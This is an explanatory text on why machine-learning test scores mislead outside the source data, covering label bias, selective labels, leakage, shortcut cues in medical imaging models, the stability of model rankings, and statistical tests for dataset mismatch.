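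A model is more likely to learn a labelling error that affects one group if it can recognise that group. Jones and Glocker tested this with eleven combinations of a medical image collection and a patient characteristic such as age or sex. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, trained models on the result, and tested them against the correct labels, which are not available in ordinary work. Accuracy fell for the mislabelled group where the images revealed group membership almost perfectly, as with sex in chest X-rays. Where the images revealed little about it, as with sex in photographs of the retina, any effect was too small to detect, apparently because the models learned the right rule from the other group.

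A proxy, something recorded in place of what the user wants to know, can mislead even when the records are accurate. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The program used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less, and at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the program's cost predictions on held-out data could not have revealed this disparity. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed even a conventional check of its quality as a measure, because it reliably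 measures how much care people use.

Collecting more data can correct underrepresentation but not biased labelling. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues, one of whom improves a smile detector for women by adding photographs of women. The other builds a program to rate job candidates and finds that it underrates women. Adding more women to the data has no effect, because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new ones reflect the same prejudice. Bernhardt and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong proportions, which developers can often correct by reweighting, from wrong labels, which require relabelling. An auditor should therefore ask who or what produced each label, and whether a perfect prediction of that label would give users what they need.

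### Outcomes that past decisions kept out of view

Sometimes the label is accurate but exists only for cases that somebody selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

A judge might see a group of defendants whose files look alike and release the half who seem reliable in person. Of those released, 10% fail to return to court, while 40% of the other half would have failed to return if released. Outcomes are recorded only for the released defendants, so a model trained on these records predicts a 10% failure rate, which matches the rate in the held-out records. But if the court followed the model and released everyone with such a file, the rate would be 25%. The files can't be used to correct the estimate because they don't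 contain what the judge observed in person.

Lenders have the same problem, since they see repayment only from applicants they accepted. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tried correcting both the training data and the evaluation. Inferring outcomes for rejected applicants and adding them to the training data helped only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was much more promising, and using the corrected figures to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by an estimated 8%. In medicine, an outcome is often recorded only if a doctor chose to order a test. A tester can look for this fault by counting the cases with no recorded outcome and finding out whose decisions left them without one.

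### Repeats on both sides of the split

Suppose the 10,000 scans came from 1,000 patients with ten scans each, and the developer puts each scan in the training set with 80% probability. For any scan in the test set, the chance that none of the patient's other nine scans is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every patient in the test set is therefore also in the training set, so a model can score well by recognising patients from their ribs.

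Leakage occurs when information that the model wouldn't have in use reaches it through the training data. Unlike the earlier routes, it means the test score is not a fair estimate even of the error at the source, because the test examples are no longer independent of the training examples. DataEval cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found 329 papers in 17 scientific fields whose results did not hold up once leakage was corrected.

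Ferrer and colleagues warn against two practices that can put related data in both the training and test sets. One is making altered copies of the data, a common way to enlarge a training set, before splitting it, and the other is cutting long recordings into pieces and scattering them across the sets. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) notes that in research on classifying encrypted internet traffic, random splits can put packets from one connection on both sides. Keeping each connection whole prevents this, but grouping data by one unit can leave other overlaps. If medical scans are grouped by patient, for example, scans from the same scanner can still appear in both sets. *Artificial intelligence for the analysis of intracoronary optical coherence tomography images*, a review of programs that analyse images from inside the heart's arteries, could not rule out leakage in the 49% of articles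 whose researchers had not split the data by patient or by whole recording.

Leakage can be widespread and still add little to a score. In the fake-news collection, 19.4% of the articles in a naive test set also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing duplicates lowered the score by only 0.7 points, because the model could recognise nearly every article by its style. The auditor needs both the number of overlapping items and the score without them.

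### Filtering before the split

Collectors often throw out blurred images, or items on which the labellers disagreed. If they do this before splitting the data, both the training and test sets lose the hard cases. Suppose they discard 10% of images as unclear, and a model gets 30% of those wrong but only 3% of the rest. The test shows an error of 3%, while a user who can't discard images gets 5.7%. In the review of heart-artery imaging, most of the articles that explained how poor frames were handled reported that frames with significant defects had been removed by hand.

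Filters can also favour difficult or interesting items. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, studied programs that forecast rain for the next half hour. Because heavy rain is rare, researchers in this field commonly fill both training and test sets with rainy cases, and they pick these by looking at what fell afterwards. If a(y) is the chance of keeping a case with outcome y, the selected data follow

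p_selected(y | x) = a(y) × p(y | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each input add up to 1. The relation between input and answer has changed, so this is more than a change in the mix of inputs. In the scheme that Metzl and colleagues used, a sequence with no rain had a 0.4% chance of selection and one with widespread rain was always kept. If widespread rain follows a certain cloud pattern one time in ten, and no rain follows otherwise, the selected data show rain after that pattern about 97% of the time. An ideal model would learn the 97%, and a test set selected in the same way would confirm it.

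Real models shifted much less than that, but the test was badly misleading. On cases drawn evenly from the whole season, a model trained on the rainy selection forecast rain over 54% more area than rain covered. On the rainy test set, the same model appeared to forecast 31% too little. A developer who trusted the second figure would have made the model forecast even more rain. Training on evenly drawn cases changed this only slightly (38% too much and 41% too little), so most of the contradiction came from the choice of test cases. Metzl and colleagues still consider rain-rich data reasonable for training, because it improved the forecasts of rain with modest drawbacks, but they object to testing on it. The question for an audit is whether the filter used information that would be unavailable when the system makes a prediction.

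### What an external test set would expose

An external test set consists of data from a place, time or collection process that supplied no training data. It works well for exposing cues tied to one site or device. The *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) gives an example in which a model that has learned to tell two scanner manufacturers apart falls to 50% once each disease has an equal share of scans from both. Scores inflated by leakage also tend to fall on new patients, and several hospital studies have measured such drops. An external set can reveal that a group is missing from the training data only if it includes that group, and a second collection of speech from office workers would probably lack the same people as the first.

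What a new test set reveals depends on what it changes. When Verma split the fake-news collection by date, the scores hardly changed because the publishers kept their styles throughout. On a separate collection of short political statements, all three models did worse than a rule that always answers "real", which is right 56% of the time. Some of that failure may come from the format, since the statements averaged 18 words and the articles about 415.

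*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes cues that come from the world itself from cues that sampling creates, using a bird classifier as its example. A signature that happens to appear on the pictures of one kind of bird is an accident of collection and will probably be absent elsewhere. But water behind waterbirds will appear in most new collections too, so a model that relies on the background will keep scoring well until it is tested on pictures of waterbirds on land.

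External data are least able to expose errors that a whole profession shares. If doctors everywhere underdiagnose a group, labels from a second hospital repeat the error. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 framework for assessing clinical AI, warns that a model may appear accurate because it reproduces historical bias in diagnosis. Hospitals can also share errors that come from their instruments. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, whose accuracy varies with skin characteristics and so between racial groups. A second hospital with the same kind of clip would record similar errors. Similarly, cost would be a poor measure of need at any insurer whose patients had equally unequal access to care. A second court would also lack outcomes for the people it kept in jail. Exposing these faults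 requires a better measure of the correct answer, such as a tissue sample, long follow-up, or outcomes for some cases that would normally have none.

A sound model can also seem to fail an external test because the second hospital uses different criteria for the same diagnosis. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) advises developers to consider whether the hospitals that will use a model apply the same diagnostic criteria as those used in its training data. It adds that when groups within a dataset were labelled by different standards, results are hard to interpret because there is no reliable ground truth to compare them with.

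### Auditing a test set

One simple way to find some of the pool's faults is to train a model on parts of the input that should not contain the answer. Verma gave a model only the subject heading of each article, and it classified every held-out article correctly, because real and fake articles never shared a heading. Ferrer and colleagues suggest training on the silent stretches of speech recordings. If a model can tell patients from volunteers by the silence, it is detecting differences in the room or the microphone. Success is strong evidence of such a cue, but failure does not rule one out, because filtering out background noise may remove the cue from the silences and leave traces of it in the speech.

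Another experiment is to train on very little data. With 2% of the training articles, Verma's model reached 95% of the score it got with all of them. That is suspicious for a task that should require checking facts, but it isn't proof, since some tasks are easy. Verma ran all the experiments with simple models in about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor.

A program can also find exact duplicates and, where the records include dates, compare the periods that the two parts cover. But the data alone often don't show whom the collectors left out or how they got the labels, so an auditor also has to question the people who made the test set:

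- Who or what will the system meet that had no way into the pool?
- Which sites, devices or publishers supplied the examples of each answer?
- Who or what produced the labels, and what would users rather know?
- Whose decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome?
- Which people, recordings or documents appear on both sides of the split?
- What dates does each part cover, and when will people use the system?
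- What did the collectors discard or favour, and did they look at the answers first?
- Which of these faults would the proposed external test set share?

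## How far scores fall outside the original source

Researchers measure source error by testing the same model on held-out data from the original source and on an external test set with correct answers from a second place, then comparing the two scores. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals do the same tasks with different patients, machines and practices.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

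For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from an Indiana network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

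| Trained on | Held-out data, same source | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons with a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Both exceptions were in Indiana, where the test data included only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% interval for the NIH-trained model there ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a drop as large as the one at Mount Sinai.

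In the last row, the model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on their combined test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two sources separately. AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the model ranks the sick patient higher. At the hospitals' overall pneumonia rates, roughly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined set match a sick patient at Mount Sinai with a healthy one at NIH. A model can order those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital, which raises its combined score. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. That ranking is no use to a doctor, who has to tell apart patients within one hospital.

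A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital can pick up the same kind of cue.

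Zech and colleagues built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to test whether models use such cues. In each cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out data | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
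| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Across the five models, the better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on held-out data and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana intervals are wide, about 0.09 either way, so the exact order of the models there is uncertain. Still, this experiment is better evidence about the cause than the first table. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia more liberally than the other hospitals' labels, which could explain part of the drops between hospitals, but the five cohorts used the same labelling and differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates.

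### COVID-19 and the single-region dataset

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many had taken their positive images from one collection and their negatives from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this design with 408 positive images, gathered from published papers and websites, and the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. The models did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

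The team expected fewer spurious cues in the Spanish data because both classes came from one region and the same research group had published them. But models trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out data and badly on outside data. The positives and negatives still came from separate repositories. One hospital had supplied all the negatives, while several had supplied the positives. The repositories also covered different periods, and imaging methods may have changed between them. Using a single region removed some of the differences between the classes, but one consistent difference is enough for a model to tell them apart.

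In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that taking both classes from one region helped somewhat. They cropped every image to the lungs to remove letters and arrows. With German positives and NIH pneumonia cases as negatives, their model had an AUC of 1.00 on held-out data and 0.38 on unseen sources. An AUC that far below 0.5 suggests that the model relied on a cue that indicated the wrong class at the new sources. With both classes from Valencia, the AUC was 0.96 on held-out data and 0.63 on unseen sources.

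A harder external test could also produce such a gap. The Spanish positives included patients whose infection showed up in a laboratory test but perhaps not on the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the gap remained, as it did with simpler models. In a more direct experiment, they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the model's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

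Even the lower external score may have been too high. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, an external test can't reveal that a network relies on it, as with the water behind the waterbirds. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. The evidence supports this as a judgement, but they did not measure how much of the rest came from such cues.

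### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from stained slices of tissue, and laboratories differ in how they stain and scan them. Many diagnostic programs start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and developers train small classifiers on the embeddings for particular diagnoses. If the embeddings reflect which laboratory produced the image as well as the disease, every classifier trained on them can use the laboratory as a cue.

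De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and added up the matches over all patches:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

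An index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the embeddings more than the centre does. Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, with an index of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings predicted the correct centre 99.3% of the time but the correct cancer type only 83.0%.

A model could encode the centre without making worse diagnoses, so the team also examined the errors. Their classifier gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. For each misclassified patch, they checked which centres the neighbours with the wrongly predicted type came from. If the centre made no difference, about one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, the closest one did more than 95% of the time, and all ten models showed the effect to some degree. The errors came largely from matching patches by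 laboratory instead of by disease.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, tested 20 models on PathoROB, a larger benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and found weaknesses in all of them. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in performance. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes one failure from this work, in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had previously sent almost only healthy samples.

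Further training can weaken these signatures considerably. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten models to make their embeddings less sensitive to scanner and stain. On PathoROB's version of the index, which uses a different scale from the original, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.81, although the original Phikon reached only 0.63. The improvement carried over to images from five Dutch centres not used in the retraining. Phikon-v2's embeddings of these images clustered by centre before retraining and by whether the tissue contained a tumour afterwards.

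The effect on diagnosis is less clear. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% gain in overall performance, calculated from the models' ranks on three benchmarks. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. They acknowledge that the robustness index does not directly measure how robust a particular diagnosis is to a shift.

Results from prostate cancer suggest that this limit matters. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) tested seven foundation models on nine slides from nine patients, all from one hospital. Classifiers trained and tested on different parts of the same slide graded 72% to 80% of patches correctly. On a slide they had not seen, they graded only 47% to 60% correctly. Virchow2, which scored highest on the original robustness index, was among the lowest at 47%. HistoEncoder did best, even though the source slide could also be identified most reliably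 from its embeddings.

Nine slides are too few to rank models with confidence, and part of the gap comes from the mix of grades. Based on the paper's counts, always guessing a slide's most common grade would be right for 55% of its patches on average, and always guessing the most common grade overall would be right for 46%. Most of the models therefore did barely better than a fixed guess on a new slide, even though the hospital had not changed.

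### Cases with small drops

Some systems score only slightly lower on external data. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed studies of CT and MRI systems that reported both internal and external results. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03. Accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1% for a system that classified bone metastases. AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for one that distinguished COVID-19 from influenza on chest CT, though that system gave fewer false alarms on the external data.

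The exception was a program that detects neck fractures. It found 85% of fractures in the original data and 86% in a group of older trauma patients, but the share of uninjured patients it wrongly flagged rose from 6% to 30%. A hospital that checked only the detection rate would have missed the increase in false alarms.

In a brain-scan study, adding artificial lesions to the training images raised the system's external AUC from 0.836 to 0.933. Its internal AUC with the added lesions was 0.95. The systems trained on data from several centres also tended to have smaller drops in score on external data.

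This is encouraging, but only six studies met the review's criteria, so the median is weak evidence about radiology in general. Suleman and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. Small and large drops are both common enough that a developer can't assume either.

### Whether the ranking survives

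A developer who accepts that scores fall outside the source might still use the source score to choose between models. If every model loses about the same amount elsewhere, the model that scores best at the source will also score best elsewhere. The evidence for this comes mainly from tests on photographs.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the rebuilt ImageNet test set described earlier, which had 10,000 images. With that many images, sampling error explains about one point of the drop at most. On the rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. That test set had 2,000 images.

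Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7. If adaptation to the old test sets were the main cause of the drop in scores, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their developers had had longer to tune them. The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions of old and new images, and the team found that choosing only the easiest new images almost restored the original scores.

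Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later traced much of the ImageNet difference to the replication itself. Recht's team had matched old and new images on how often labellers agreed that an image fit its label. Because these measurements were noisy, new images that seemed as clear as the old ones were less clear on average. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point difference remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. A small flaw in how a team selects images can evidently lower every model's score by several points.

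Models changed order only when their scores were close. The top ImageNet model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart, and both scored 72.2% on the new images.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models at the source against their accuracy elsewhere. The points often lay close to a straight line. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, a line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of source data moved it along the line but not off it.

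The line is straight only after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹, which stretches the two ends of the accuracy scale. To show how such a line can arise, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case in which the inputs of two classes form two round clouds of points. Elsewhere, the distance between the clouds is multiplied by α and their spread by γ, and both clouds may also shift in a random direction. Then, for any classifier that draws a straight boundary,

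Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at the source)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, models that score 80%, 95% and 99% at the original source score about 72%, 88% and 95% elsewhere, so their scores fall but their ranking stays the same.

The result depends on conditions that real shifts can violate. The random part of the shift must be unrelated to what the models have learned, the inputs must have many dimensions, and the spread must change by the same factor in every direction. The team checked the last condition on CIFAR-10. The line explained 44% of the variation when they added noise that was equal in all directions, and 93% when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images.

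A spurious cue that fails elsewhere violates the condition about what the models have learned. In Miller and colleagues' data on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models that were 95% accurate at the source scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Training on other data can also move a model off the line. On a set of wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained on the photographs alone.

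### When the ranking reverses

The invented chest scans showed how a spurious cue can put the wrong model first. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an extreme example. Its objects have a shape, which determines the answer, and a colour, which agrees with the answer in a chosen share of the training cases. In the external test, the colour disagrees with the answer as often as it agreed in training. When the colour agreed 98% of the time in training, an ordinary model scored nearly 99% on data from the original source and 14% on the external test. A model that used only the shape scored near 85% on both. Few real cues reverse so completely, so the simulation shows that such a drop is possible but does not measure how common it is.

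The effect is milder with real photographs. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), raising the share of white trucks in the data from 75% to 90% increased the score for trucks by 4.2% on test data with the same bias but lowered it by 21% on unbiased data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals in several datasets without planting a cue. They also pointed out that researchers who compare models on external data often use source scores to choose which versions to test. If the version that performs best elsewhere has a mediocre source score, they never test it and so miss the reversal.

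Labelling errors can also reverse the relationship between source and external accuracy. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the two rose together when few training labels were wrong. With more wrong labels and a spurious cue, models with higher source accuracy tended to have lower external accuracy. On satellite images, the two rose together again when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted every wrong label.

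Source and external scores can rise together in a straight line across a whole external test set, even though the relation reverses in part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard external test sets for examples that the best models at the source tended to get wrong. They found groups of examples with a common meaning in which the usual relation did not hold. A search for failures will always find some, so the finding depends on excluding examples that are merely hard, which the team did, according to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

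The line can even be an artefact of which models are plotted. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, studied income prediction across US states and Puerto Rico and found that many of their models gave every person the same answer. The accuracy of such a model is just the share of people for whom that answer is right, so it does not measure skill. Yet including these models made the correlation look stronger. Anyone relying on a published line should check that it still holds among the models they would seriously consider.

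### Reading level and rank from a source score

A model's score at the original source isn't enough to estimate its score elsewhere. The measured changes run from about one point of accuracy for bone metastases to a fall in AUC from 1.00 to 0.38 for COVID-19, so there is no standard amount to subtract. The source score isn't an upper limit either. Zech and colleagues note that a model tested on noisy labels at the source could score higher on an external set of clear, carefully labelled cases.

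It is safer to infer how models will rank in a new place than what they will score there, but only if the models were trained on the same data, their original scores are well apart, and the new place differs in ways that have little to do with the correct answers. New photographs collected by the original procedure meet this last condition. Medical images often don't, because the diagnosis tends to be correlated with the hospital and the scanner.

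A small external sample can catch the worst mistakes. Suppose two models both score 95% at the source, but at the new hospital one would score 95% and the other 50%, as happened with the tissue images. If they classified 95 and 50 of 100 labelled cases from different patients correctly, the exact 95% intervals would be about 89% to 98% and 40% to 60%. A sample of 100 is easily enough to reject the second model, but far too small to choose between models that differ by a point or two.

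## Measuring the mismatch and reweighting the test data

Inputs from the place of use are often easy to collect, but labelling them takes a lot of work. A car's camera records thousands of images in an hour, and someone has to mark the pedestrians in each one. Developers therefore often have a labelled test set from the source and a large unlabelled sample from the place of use. Comparing the two can reveal a mismatch, and under certain assumptions developers can also correct the test score for it.

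### Comparing recorded conditions

If both sets come with records of conditions such as light and weather, the developer can compare how often each condition occurs. Suppose a pedestrian detector's test set has 900 day images and 100 night images, but half of the images in use are night images. A test set of 1,000 with the right proportions would have 500 of each. The chi-squared statistic measures the gap between the observed and expected counts:

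χ² = sum over conditions of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Here χ² is 320 + 320 = 640. If the test set were a random draw from the place of use, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the mismatch.

As noted earlier, χ² rejects even good matches in very large datasets. If 50.2% of the test images were day images, it would be 0.016 with 1,000 images but 16 with a million. Stefani and colleagues therefore turned to Cramér's V, which divides out the number of examples n:

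V = √(χ² / n)

V is 0.8 for the test set with 900 day images, and 0.004 for the one with 50.2% day images, whatever its size. They also used the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

K = sum over conditions of expected share × ln(expected share / observed share)

K is zero for a perfect match and becomes large when something common in use is scarce in the test set. It is 0.51 for the set with 900 day images. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests counting a V of 0.4 or a K of 0.5 as a failure.

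K becomes infinite if the test set has no examples of a condition that occurs in use, so the team replaces a share of zero with one in a million. K then depends on the replacement value. In the earlier table of eight combinations, the test set had no encounters on country roads at night in rain, and K is 0.47 with the team's value but 0.19 with one in a thousand. Reporting empty categories separately is clearer.

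Checking one condition at a time, as the team did, can miss a mismatch in how the conditions combine. In the same table, V is exactly 0 for light, for weather and for type of road, but 0.57 across their eight combinations.

The "good" rating for simulated altitudes is probably a mistake. It came from a published V of 0.17, and by the formula above, V can't be smaller than the sum of the absolute differences between observed and expected shares. A V of 0.17 would therefore mean that moving about 8% of the data to other intervals could produce a perfect match, which is hard to reconcile with data so much more tightly clustered than the target. For two of the team's better-matched conditions, the published V is also about a tenth of what K implies. The "fail" rating from K, which was 1.04, seems more believable.

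### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Tests on recorded conditions miss differences in conditions that nobody recorded. A more general check is to train a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs collected at the place of use. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses this method in detail. The developer takes equal numbers of inputs from the two sources, labels each with its origin, and holds some of them out. The classifier trains on the rest and then predicts the origin of the held-out inputs. If both sets came from the same distribution, it would be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-out inputs, its accuracy would then exceed 52.6% by chance only about 5% of the time.

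As with any split, frames from one drive have to stay on the same side. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

The accuracy is easy to misread. In the day-night example, a classifier that looks only at the light does best by guessing "test set" for every day image and "place of use" for every night image. It correctly labels 90% of the test images and 50% of the others, or 70% overall, even though the mismatch is severe. If one input in 1,000 at the place of use shows something absent from the test set, and the sets are otherwise alike, no classifier can expect to beat 50.05%. But a harmless difference in how two cameras compress their files could give 100%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the examples the classifier labels most confidently, since these indicate where the sets differ.

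Researchers in image recognition have long used a version of this test called "Name That Dataset". Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to recognise which of 12 popular collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even with only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

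Later collections were far larger and drew on much more of the internet, but a network could still tell them apart. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested three of them: YFCC, which contains photographs from the sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from the wider web. Their network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, while guessing would get a third right. Twenty researchers who did the same task, with as much time and as many example images as they wanted, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection, and accuracy on held-out images fell to about 33%.

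### The dispute over image resolution

Liu and He tested whether the network was relying on technical traces such as compression. They blurred the images, added noise, changed the colours or shrank them. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, and they took this as a sign that the network had learned something about the images' content.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the accuracy mostly reflects the images' original resolution. The three collections contain images of different sizes. Developers resize every image before training, but resizing a small image leaves different traces from resizing a large one. They were suspicious because one of Liu and He's networks, with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, had reached 72.4% accuracy, far above that of the human researchers.

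Their most convincing experiment used computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Three networks trained on the real collections assigned 75% to 83% of the 100 by 100 pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common, and about half of the 640 by 640 textures to CC, where that larger size is common. When the team shrank all the real images and then enlarged them again, which disturbs the traces, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

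In another experiment, they shrank each image, enlarged it back to its original size and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences were right 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than networks trained on the images themselves. But resizing changes an image most along its edges, so the differences probably preserve the outlines of objects, which makes this result weaker evidence than it seems. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) found that outlines alone gave an accuracy of 71% to 73%.

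Zeng and colleagues also have the best evidence that the content differs. They had a model describe each image in words and trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. The classifier was right 64% of the time with short descriptions and 66% with long ones. Descriptions contain no pixels, so resolution could affect them only indirectly.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose replacing the classifier with clustering. They had a program sort the images into three groups by content, without telling it which collection each came from, and checked how well the groups matched the collections. The best match was 47%, which they call near chance. Clustering also ignored resolution, as they intended. A classifier could distinguish images from artificially sharpened copies 95% of the time, while clustering scored 50%. But clustering groups images by their largest differences, and two collections can differ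 in other ways. If images group mainly into indoor and outdoor scenes, clustering could miss a large difference in the share of night scenes.

Although their conclusions differ, both teams found many outdoor scenes in YFCC and many graphics or product pictures in DataComp. The 84.7% therefore seems to reflect both a real difference in content and a strong technical trace, and it doesn't measure either one separately.

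The technical trace may still affect the detector, however. The chest X-ray models described earlier relied on hospital and scanner differences that had nothing to do with disease. A developer can check for this directly by processing the labelled test images to resemble the new camera's output and seeing whether the detector's error changes.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot settle

A comparison between the test set and the place of use can be no more reliable than the sample taken from the place of use. Torralba and Efros noted that measuring a dataset's bias would mean comparing it with the real visual world, which would have to be represented by another dataset, possibly also biased. If a company's trial cars drove only in summer, a test set without snow would match their images well, even if customers would later drive in snow.

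Even a perfect sample of inputs doesn't contain the correct answers, so it can't reveal concept shift, such as the rise in wages since the 1994 census. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for programs that list several possible answers when they are unsure. They construct two places of use with identical inputs but different correct answers for some of them. No method can tell the two apart from unlabelled data, however much it has. A method that must be reliable for every class in both places therefore has to list extra answers, which makes it less useful in one of them.

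Labels from the place of use solve this, though the number needed grows with the number of classes. Suppose there are ten classes, and the program's list of possible answers should include the correct one at least 90% of the time for each class. With Han and colleagues' method at 95% confidence, if the developer has fewer than 57 labelled examples of a class, the program must include that class in every list.

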